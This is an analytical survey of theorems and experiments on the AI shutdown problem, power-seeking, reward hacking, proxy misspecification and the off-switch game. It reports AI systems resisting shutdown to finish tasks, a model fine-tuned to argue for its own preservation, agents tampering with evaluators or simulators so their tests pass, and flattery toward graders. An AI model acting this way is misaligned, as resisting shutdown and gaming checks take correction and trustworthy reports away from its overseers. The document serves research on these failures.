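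Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down permanently and the others lead to further states. The agent visited none of these states during training and can never return to any that it did visit. In the household robot example, the owner has moved the robot to a new house with a new off switch by the front door.

Their proof relies on recurrent states, which are states that the agent can be certain of returning to repeatedly. In this model the robot collects the reward for being off only once, but it collects a recurrent state's reward on every visit. Let V be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. A room that the robot reaches on its third step and can revisit every second step has V = 4.3 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.7, V is only 0.96, and the proof works only if V is above 1.

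Suppose that shutdown is the best choice under some goal in the set. Its reward must then be at least V times the room's reward, and so larger than the room's reward. Now swap the two:

- Before the swap, with V = 4.3, a reward of 10 for being off and 2 for the room, shutdown is worth 10 and the room 8.6.
- After the swap, shutdown is worth 2 and the room 43.

After the swap, the robot avoids shutdown. The swap changes rewards only in states the robot never visited in training, so the new goal fits the training exactly as well as the old one. With n suitable recurrent states there are n such swaps, so for each goal that leads the robot to accept shutdown, at least n lead it to avoid shutdown. The share of goals that lead it to avoid shutdown is therefore at least n/(n + 1), or 99.9% with 1,000 such states.

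Visits add up in this way only for certain kinds of goal. Tarsney objects that theorems of this type assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards over time, or was trained to maximise one. A robot that cared only about whether the mug ended up in the cupboard would gain nothing from visiting the same room twice.

The step from "most goals in the set" to "the agent will probably avoid shutdown" also assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. Suppose the robot switched itself off on request ten thousand times in the old house during training. Under this assumption, that training has no effect on what the robot values in places it has not been, so a goal that gives the highest reward to being off in the new house is no more likely than one that gives it to being in the new kitchen. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI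 agents, describes the result as still relying on an idealisation, which now concerns compatibility with training instead of optimality. Krakovna and Kramar list the equal likelihood of goals among their simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

### The albino snake

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this assumption is plainly false of leading AI systems. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. If past experience did not affect behavior in unfamiliar cases, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with each additional misdeed available. But people who have learned not to steal don't need a separate lesson for albino snakes. Thorstad argues that trained systems likewise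 learn to represent features such as theft and danger, and that these features carry over to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

He grants that performance in unfamiliar situations is imperfect. He also thinks there may be a good, similar argument that current training gives systems too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks. But that would be a claim about actual training, and the theorem doesn't support it.

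A defender of the theorem's conclusion can agree that systems generalise but question whether they will generalise the right lesson. The CoinRun agent learned a feature that applied to new levels, but it was the wrong feature. If every training episode rewards a finished task, "finish the task" and "do what the operator wants" may fit the training data equally well until an operator asks the agent to stop halfway. A system that groups situations by their meaning will then apply the wrong lesson to every shutdown request, whereas a system with random values in new states would sometimes stop.

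*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an experiment on this kind of transfer. The researchers trained language models on single question-and-answer pairs in which the model treated its continued operation as worth preserving. One answer, to the question "Are you alive?", explained that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. They then tested the models in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, each lasting up to eight turns, and a judge scored the self-preservation in each from 1 to 10. Models trained on one version of the answers showed the strongest self-preservation, and the judge gave one of the conversations an 8 for clear advocacy without refusal or deception. The researchers taught this trait on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

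This reply gives a good reason to worry about shutdown, but it no longer relies on the theorem. The danger now depends on which features training favours, and counting states cannot determine that. Thorstad also expects mistaken lessons to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. A language model can explain why it would be a mistake to hoard keys and ignore chests, but the simple key-collecting agent could not.

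### Replacing ignorance with noise

A robot could also fall between learning nothing about new states and learning everything, by learning their values with some error. Suppose that the true value of shutdown is 1 and that of each of 1,000 alternatives is 0. The robot has learned the value of shutdown correctly, but its estimate for each alternative contains an independent, normally distributed error. It picks the option with the highest estimated value.

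The robot's choice depends on its largest overestimate. Among 1,000 normal errors, the largest averages about 3.2 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the most overrated alternative appears to be worth about 0.65, and the robot usually chooses shutdown. With a standard deviation of 0.4, that figure rises to about 1.3, and the robot usually chooses an alternative instead. The table gives the chance that shutdown keeps the highest estimated value.

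| Standard deviation of error | 10 alternatives | 1,000 alternatives | 1,000,000 alternatives | 1,000 alternatives sharing one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 99.97% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 99.6% | 65% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 94% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 99.4% |

With 1,000 recurrent states, Krakovna and Kramar's assumption would make the robot avoid shutdown at least 99.9% of the time, however much it had learned elsewhere. Here, with the same number of alternatives, the robot can be nearly certain to accept shutdown or nearly certain to avoid it, depending on the size of the error. More options still make avoidance more likely, as the power-seeking theorems suggest, but the effect grows slowly. At a standard deviation of 0.2, shutdown remains the most likely outcome even after a thousandfold increase in the number of alternatives.

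Independent errors are also simple to reduce if they come from random variation in people's feedback, because four times as much feedback halves their standard deviation. For the robot with 1,000 alternatives, that would lower the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.2, and the robot would go from almost never choosing shutdown to almost always choosing it.

The last column covers the case where a single misunderstanding affects every alternative equally, as in the earlier example of the rooms. Shutdown then stops being the best option only when the error exceeds 1. When half of the variance is shared and half independent, shutdown stays best about six times in ten at a standard deviation of 0.4. An error in the estimate for shutdown itself also counts as shared, because it affects every comparison.

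Shared errors do less harm here only because they are as likely to be too low as too high. If the trainers instead always rewarded finished work, so that the robot overrated every option that keeps it running by 1.2, it would rate shutdown below all 1,000 alternatives. It would avoid shutdown even if it had only one alternative. As with the polite owner's reactions, more feedback would not correct the mistake.

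### Shutdown tests on language models

How real systems behave in unfamiliar shutdown situations is an empirical question. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) as the most comprehensive assessment available when he wrote. They gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

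Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the models were instructed to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% with an added instruction to comply even if this interfered with the task, and to 2% with an instruction that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad also cites work by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind, who built a similar but stricter test that counted any response other than immediately running the command as a failure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without advance warning and in 84% when the prompt told it to allow a shutdown. It always complied when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and that running the command was the way to accept it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini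 also complied in all 500 runs with these instructions. Telling the models that a newer model would replace them did not change the results, and all three always complied when the request came after they had finished the task.

These results are strong evidence against a survival drive that overrides clear instructions in this setting, but weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. A model that stays on to finish its maths is doing roughly what Omohundro predicted of an agent with a task, and the clearer prompts worked by changing which instruction took priority. The results also fit badly with the idea that training leaves behaviour in new situations unconstrained, since a change of wording took Grok 4 from 72% to 2%. This last comparison may be partly misleading, because developers train models to follow instructions and the situation may not have been new to the models in the theorem's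 sense.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) ran a larger test, inserting a shutdown request at different points in recordings of AI agents at work. It used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software tasks), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). Testing each one with seven models, six kinds of request and ten insertion points gave 63,000 trials. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator.

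Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. Some agents carried on even after confirming the signature, and these cases made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat. The agents' stated reasons included the importance of finishing the task and doubts about the request. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three sources, agents failed least often when the message was that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This is what one would expect if agents carried on mainly to finish their work, not to survive.

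Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23.0%. Some of this may be caution rather than resistance, because an unsigned message may come from an attacker, and anyone could stop an agent that obeyed every such message. When Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown messages in files that the agents read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen never did, and Fable 5 did once.

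All these tests give the agent a goal in its instructions. Biyani and colleagues point out that the tests therefore provide little evidence about an agent pursuing a misaligned goal it acquired in training, the case Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns. Their test would also score an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown.

### Instrumental behaviour during training

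Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, studied how the behaviour changes during training. They tested 16 checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. The earliest had learned from example answers. The next had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and the rest came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and code. Each checkpoint responded to the same 76 tasks, which covered evading shutdown, copying itself, deception and similar behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the behaviour being tested.

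The share that did was 25.0% at the first checkpoint and 38.2% after the comparisons. It peaked at 46.1% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% in the final model. In a larger model from the same family, tested only at the first and last stages, it fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

The decline is better supported than the peak. The drop between the smaller model's first and last checkpoints is significant in two statistical tests, although the paper reports different p-values for them in its abstract (0.015 and 0.03) and main text (0.009 and 0.02). The checkpoints on either side of the peak scored 34.2% and 38.2%, and each task is worth 1.3 percentage points. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% for the final model. The 1,024-token cap on each response could also matter, because a reasoning model that thinks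 longer may reach it before describing a plan.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct maths and code give a model little direct incentive to preserve itself or gather resources. If so, the decline doesn't contradict Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which concerns what happens across many settings of the reward function, since OLMo-3's training used only one. Testing the theorem's prediction would require training the same model many times with its rewards rearranged. To test Krakovna and Kramar's prediction, researchers would have to train many agents to behave identically in familiar states, then count how many avoid shutdown in a new one. Commercial models are a poor substitute for either sample because their developers choose the rewards and keep adjusting them when they dislike the results.

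## Theorems about incomplete and inaccurate objectives

Power-seeking theorems leave out the designer's attempt to say what she wants. In another family of models, a designer states an objective, gets part of it wrong and gives it to a capable agent. Some of these models make value specification look nearly impossible, because in them almost any mistake allows a disaster.

### What the objective leaves out

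Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. Her utility rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world to raise a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes.

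Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers ask only for revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes for those two, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. If diversity and well-being can drop to 0, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, for a utility of 14.1.

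If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute a little further, use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, and raise its score.

The main theorem concerns how far utility can fall. It assumes that, for any level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach at least that level form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or takes utility below that level. This holds if each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resources as it grows. Given compactness, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to any chosen level or lower, provided the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough for that level.

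The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows that whether a proxy does harm can depend on how far above the floor the world starts. In his example, utility is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below 0, and the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising happiness gives a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each (a utility of 6) but a gain for one that started with 2 of each (a utility of 4). Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't by itself determine whether a proxy does harm.

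Neth also finds the condition too strict, because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest value. Proxies can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem's "arbitrarily bad" conclusion therefore comes partly from the assumption that human values have no worst case.

### Omission and error

A small example shows the difference between an objective that leaves something out and one that gets it slightly wrong. A household robot has 10 hours to divide between x hours of cleaning and y hours of cooking, and its owner's true utility is ln x + ln y. The first hour of each task is much more valuable than the last, and utility falls without limit as either x or y approaches zero.

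| Objective the robot maximises | Cleaning | Cooking | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln x + ln y (the true one) | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y | 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| ln x | 10 | 0 | no lower limit |
| 0.6x + 0.4y | 10 | 0 | no lower limit |

If a robot learns weights of 0.6 and 0.4 from its owner's behaviour, her utility falls by 0.04. Even with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, she still gets dinner. Omitting cooking from the objective is a different kind of mistake, because the robot then leaves no time for it.

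The unlimited loss also depends on the logarithm in the owner's utility function. If her utility were √x + √y, omitting cooking would reduce it from 4.47 to 3.16, a loss of 29%. If her utility were still logarithmic but one hour of cooking were guaranteed, the robot whose objective includes only cleaning would leave her with a utility of 2.20, the same as she gets from the robot with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

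The last row shows that a complete list of attributes is not enough. That objective includes both tasks, and its weights are the harmless 0.6 and 0.4, but it treats every hour of cleaning as equally valuable. Moving an hour from cooking to cleaning always raises the score by 0.2, so the robot moves every cooking hour to cleaning. The learned weights were safe only because the robot already knew that each task has diminishing returns.

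*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. When the possible outcomes are bounded, optimizing such a proxy can lead to any outcome on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no attribute can rise without another falling. How bad the result can be therefore depends on the worst point on the frontier. In one of the paper's examples, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

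Another of their theorems is bleaker. It assumes training guarantees that the proxy is nearly right on all but a tiny share of possible states. If the states form a continuous range, some proxy that meets this guarantee still gives its highest score to the worst state. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the true value function at its lowest point. Making the spike thinner lets the proxy meet a stricter guarantee, and a strong enough optimiser finds the spike however thin it is.

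Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this proxy is not natural and that they have shown only that such proxies exist. Like the power-seeking theorems, their model does not establish how likely training is to produce one. The spike does show that a low average error guarantees nothing about an agent that searches for the cases where the error is large.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy is guaranteed not to lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected total of one reward and lowers that of the other, and unhackable otherwise.

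In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because the robot can only increase its reward by cleaning more of the rewarded rooms, and each one makes up for the loss of a clean kitchen.

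That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy of cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while a policy of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9. Their true values are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The same thing happens in every finite MDP. As with the visit distributions in the power-seeking theorems, a policy's expected total reward varies linearly with how often it collects each reward. A randomising agent can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows by adjusting its action probabilities. For any two reward functions, some small shift raises one total and lowers the other, unless the two rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same total. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are therefore unhackable only if they are equivalent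 or one of them is trivial.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, since both sets still leave room for small shifts in every direction. Restricting to a finite set does help, because Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. They gradually turn the true reward into one that reverses some of its rankings, and stop as soon as two policies that the true reward ranked differently tie. The resulting proxy no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it reverses no ranking.

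A designer who compares only a few policies can use this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under the corrected reward. The guarantee is very limited, but it covers the choice between keeping the reference policy and replacing it with the other one.

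Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. This inference holds only if "safely" means "with no loss at all". By their definition of hackability, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are hackable because moving from 5 hours of cooking to 4 raises the proxy but lowers true utility by 0.04. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out more generally that knowing a proxy is hackable does not tell us whether the resulting policy is harmful, let alone catastrophic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls Skalse and colleagues' definition clearly too restrictive and argues that a better one needs a threshold for how low the true reward must fall.

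Skalse and colleagues accept much of this. They call their definition arguably too strict and point out that it counts cases nobody would worry about, such as a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change for no extra proxy reward. Their theorem rules out one kind of guarantee but doesn't show how much harm a typical error does.

### Means mistaken for ends

Optimizing a slightly wrong objective can sometimes lose nearly everything of value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that confuse what people want with what they do to get it. For example, a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy.

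Their model has three states. In the common state, which has a reward of 0, the agent can try to move on but succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an instrumental state, which has a reward of −1 and where it can stay indefinitely. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M, and then it returns to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step. If the proxy gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1 and is correct everywhere else, staying there earns 5 per step by the proxy, while moving on earns about 1.03. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

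This error can arise naturally when the proxy mixes a state's reward with its value, meaning the future reward a person expects from that state. The instrumental state has a high value because it is one step from the goal. With these numbers, a proxy that is 97% reward and 3% value traps the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect when M is large enough and ε small enough.

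They identify two conditions behind the result:

- The states with high reward are ones the agent cannot visit often.
- Other states have high value and rewards well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The usual method of learning rewards can cause the confusion by itself. People choose between short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they compare the total reward within each clip. Suppose they also consider what is likely to happen after each clip, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state. Then, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function, up to a constant. This is another case of a misspecified human model.

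In a 2018 study, an agent trained on a learned reward for *Montezuma's Revenge* behaved this way, climbing to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and staying there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps coaxing patients through one-minute abstentions and never cures them, since a cured patient would provide no more reward. Even an agent meant to shut down could keep running to collect more reward if it were rewarded for each step towards shutdown.

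The theorem covers only the three-state example, and a general version is left to future work. Whether the error is "slight" also depends on the comparison. The smallest error that traps the agent in this example raises the instrumental state's reward by about 2, which is small compared with the terminal reward of 100 but twice what the best policy earns per step.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

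Large language models often learn from a reward model, a network trained on people's ratings to score outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a system produces three outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common outputs in the right order but overrates the rare one, which has a superficial feature that the model scores highly.

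Suppose the system now draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The averages are then as follows.

| Outputs drawn | Learned reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A little selection helps because it usually picks the best output over the mediocre one, but heavy selection almost always picks the overrated output. The learned reward never falls as selection increases, so someone who watches only that reward gets no warning when the outputs get worse.

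Experiments show the same rise and fall. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the best-known measurements, in which Gao and colleagues (2023) optimised outputs against one reward model and checked them with a held-out reference model. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier chose the best of N candidates, and true reward peaked near N = 512, then fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048. With a verifier that executed the candidates, true reward kept rising, reaching 0.83. The search was the same in both cases, so the fall came from the learned verifier's errors.

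Not every imperfect reward leads to this decline. Maier and colleagues describe results in which it depends on how common extreme errors are relative to extreme quality. If extreme quality is more common, a very high score usually reflects real quality, and optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

The damage in current models rarely looks like collapse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learn to look good under evaluation through padding, flattery, reasoning that misrepresents how they reached an answer, or tampering with the evaluator. The harm ranges from time wasted on padding to scores that, after tampering, may no longer depend on the work.

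### When errors become catastrophic

A simple bound explains why some of these errors are harmless. If the proxy is within δ of the true reward in every state the agent can reach, the policy that maximizes the proxy earns at most 2δ less true reward per step than the best policy. This is because the proxy can underrate the best policy by at most δ per step and overrate the chosen one by at most δ. A catastrophe therefore requires a large error in some state the agent can reach. The bound depends on the largest error among reachable states, whereas training usually reduces the average error on the states it samples.

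Even a large error in a reachable state may do no harm. The proxy with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is badly wrong about days with almost no cooking, but the robot never chooses such a day because the proxy also gives it a very low value. The outcome is catastrophic when three conditions hold: the proxy still rewards movement towards an extreme, the environment lets the agent get there, and true utility falls steeply on the way. Omitting an attribute creates the first condition, because the proxy does not penalize the loss of that attribute. A linear proxy or a misplaced reward for a subgoal can also create it.

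Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable agent would almost always find such an extreme. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and receives reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid either trick once she had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

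Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem about the minimum information an objective must carry about the designer's preferences. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent must reach a safe outcome 90% of the time, the objective must carry at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte. They expect the requirement to be far larger in practice, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because an outcome is a long history of observations and any particular one is very unlikely to be attainable.

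The estimate depends on assuming that the outcomes' rewards are independent. Under that assumption, forbidding an agent to loosen the safety thresholds on Monday gives it no information about whether it may loosen them on Tuesday. The paper also considers groups of outcomes that share a reward, but it still treats the groups as independent of one another and leaves fuller kinds of generalisation to future work. Thorstad's objection about the albino snake applies here too, since a single rule such as "do not disable safety equipment" covers an enormous number of histories if the agent has learned to recognise what counts as disabling it. The theorem makes a good case against specifying values outcome by outcome, but a much weaker one against teaching an agent concepts it can apply to new situations.

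### Limiting the agent or updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their negative result no longer holds if the robot doesn't change any attribute missing from the proxy. The designer can then build the proxy from her true utility with those attributes fixed at their current levels, so any increase in the proxy also increases her true utility. But the robot must then avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed for it.

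Their other remedy lets the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This isn't enough if the robot may waste resources, because it could do great harm for a tiny gain before the first update. The plan with the best worst case is then to switch it off at once. They therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces one attribute only to increase another. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility.

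In the ten-hour example, suppose the robot starts with 2 hours of cleaning and 8 of cooking. An extra hour of cleaning is worth more than an hour of cooking, so the owner can safely ask for cleaning alone, as long as she intervenes by the time the split reaches 5 and 5. She doesn't need to write down her whole utility function, but she must know what she would value more of next, and the robot must move slowly enough for her to react. Combining updates with protection for unmentioned attributes guarantees that the robot approaches the best possible state, under added assumptions about the shape of utility and the resource limit.

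Limiting optimisation is a cruder option. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the designer can convey any information about her preferences, optimising some proxy by some limited amount will do better than an uninformed policy, as long as the policies that look equally good in advance actually differ. The proof doesn't specify that amount. In the table of drawn outputs, the best stopping point was four, which could be found only by using the column of true acceptability.

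The designer can update the objective to reflect what she notices later, but this assumes that the robot will let her. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explicitly require that the robot not hinder the person's ability to adjust the proxy. A robot that is certain its current proxy is right has a reason to hinder her, while one that remains uncertain about what she wants may have a reason to let her intervene.

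## The off-switch game

When a person reaches for a robot's off switch, she reveals something about what she wants, and a robot unsure of her wishes can use that evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents this idea in a model small enough to solve exactly. Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the paper was partly meant to persuade colleagues. His supervisor, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, kept meeting people in the field who did not see that giving a machine a task also gives it a reason to stay switched on.

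The game concerns a single action, whose utility for the human is U. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either approve it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same payoff, because the robot aims to maximise the human's utility.

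Acting at once stands for every way of escaping oversight, including disabling the off switch. Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP that the robot gets to decide whether anyone can stop it because the game is about the incentive to bypass oversight.

### Why waiting is never worse

Suppose the human approves the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is never less than the robot gets from acting (U) or switching off (0). Waiting therefore cannot be worse on average, whatever probabilities the robot assigns to the values of U. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average than both alternatives.

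The advantage of waiting over acting is the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm if it is. The advantage of waiting over switching off is the probability that the action is beneficial times the average benefit if it is. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two amounts.

Russell illustrates the result with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a traveller. It treats the hotel's utility for her as equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once yields 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she has a 60% chance of approving, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking yields 0.6 × 30 = 18. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a more confident assistant, whose range runs from −10 to 90. Booking at once now yields 40, and asking yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The second assistant still asks,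 but asking gains it only 0.5, compared with 8 for the first.

An ordinary MDP agent that can never learn more about its rewards behaves exactly as if each uncertain reward were equal to its average, so the first assistant would treat the hotel as worth 10 and book it. The off switch matters because the traveller's answer depends on U. If she tossed a coin instead, asking would yield 5 on average, which is worse than booking. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from her either, so it is indifferent to asking a person who never makes mistakes and has a reason to bypass a person who does.

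This proof is short because it relies on substantial assumptions: the human knows what the action is worth to her, the robot aims to maximize her utility, and the robot can learn about her wishes only from her answer. The robot's prior beliefs hardly matter if she never makes mistakes, but they become important once she can.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer her a big red off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and she does not.

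For less extreme cases, they assume a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. She approves an action worth U with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how noisy her decisions are. With β = 20, she approves a hotel worth −20 to her 27% of the time, but one worth −60 less than 5% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

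Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U), the human's responsiveness, is how fast her probability of approval rises with U, and E averages it over the robot's belief. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, she corrects the robot by switching it off.

The formula comes from comparing waiting with acting when μ is positive. Waiting yields E[π(U) × U], which equals μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)] by a standard identity for normal distributions. Subtracting μ, the yield from acting, leaves the variance term, σ² × E[π′(U)], minus μ times the probability that she switches the robot off. The robot would lose the subtracted amount if she switched it off at random with that probability, and it gains the variance term because her decisions depend on what the action is worth.

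The two hotel beliefs have different means but the same variance, 833. Replacing each belief with a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, and setting β = 20, gives the first assistant an incentive to ask of 7.3 − 4.1 = 3.2 and the second an incentive of 4.9 − 7.4 = −2.5. The first assistant therefore asks the traveller and the second books without asking, although the traveller is equally reliable in both cases.

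Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that under these assumptions the robot waits if and only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). The first assistant therefore waits when β is at most about 42, and the second when β is at most about 10. Learning also lowers this limit on noise. If the first assistant halved its standard deviation while its mean stayed at 10, its limit would fall to a quarter of its previous value.

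### Errors at a fixed rate

People also mislead machines about things that matter to them. Neth mentions garbled speech, lies and self-deception, and he supposes that the traveller's answer is wrong with the same small probability e whatever the hotel is worth. With the second belief, asking then yields

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

This falls below 40, the value of booking at once, when e exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation for the first belief gives 18 − 26e, which falls below 10 only when e exceeds about 31%. As the assistant becomes more confident that booking is right, a much lower rate of human error is enough to make it stop asking.

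Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, generalise the calculation to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They prove that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. Acting and waiting differ only when she blocks the action. A robot that prefers acting to switching itself off will therefore act without asking if

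P(good) × P(blocked if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(blocked if bad) × average loss

The printed theorem and its corollary mix up some labels, but this condition follows from the theorem's proof. Wängberg and colleagues treat a fallible human as a rational one who sometimes maximises the opposite of her utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive. The assumption is harmless here because a person with only two options can err only by picking the worse one.

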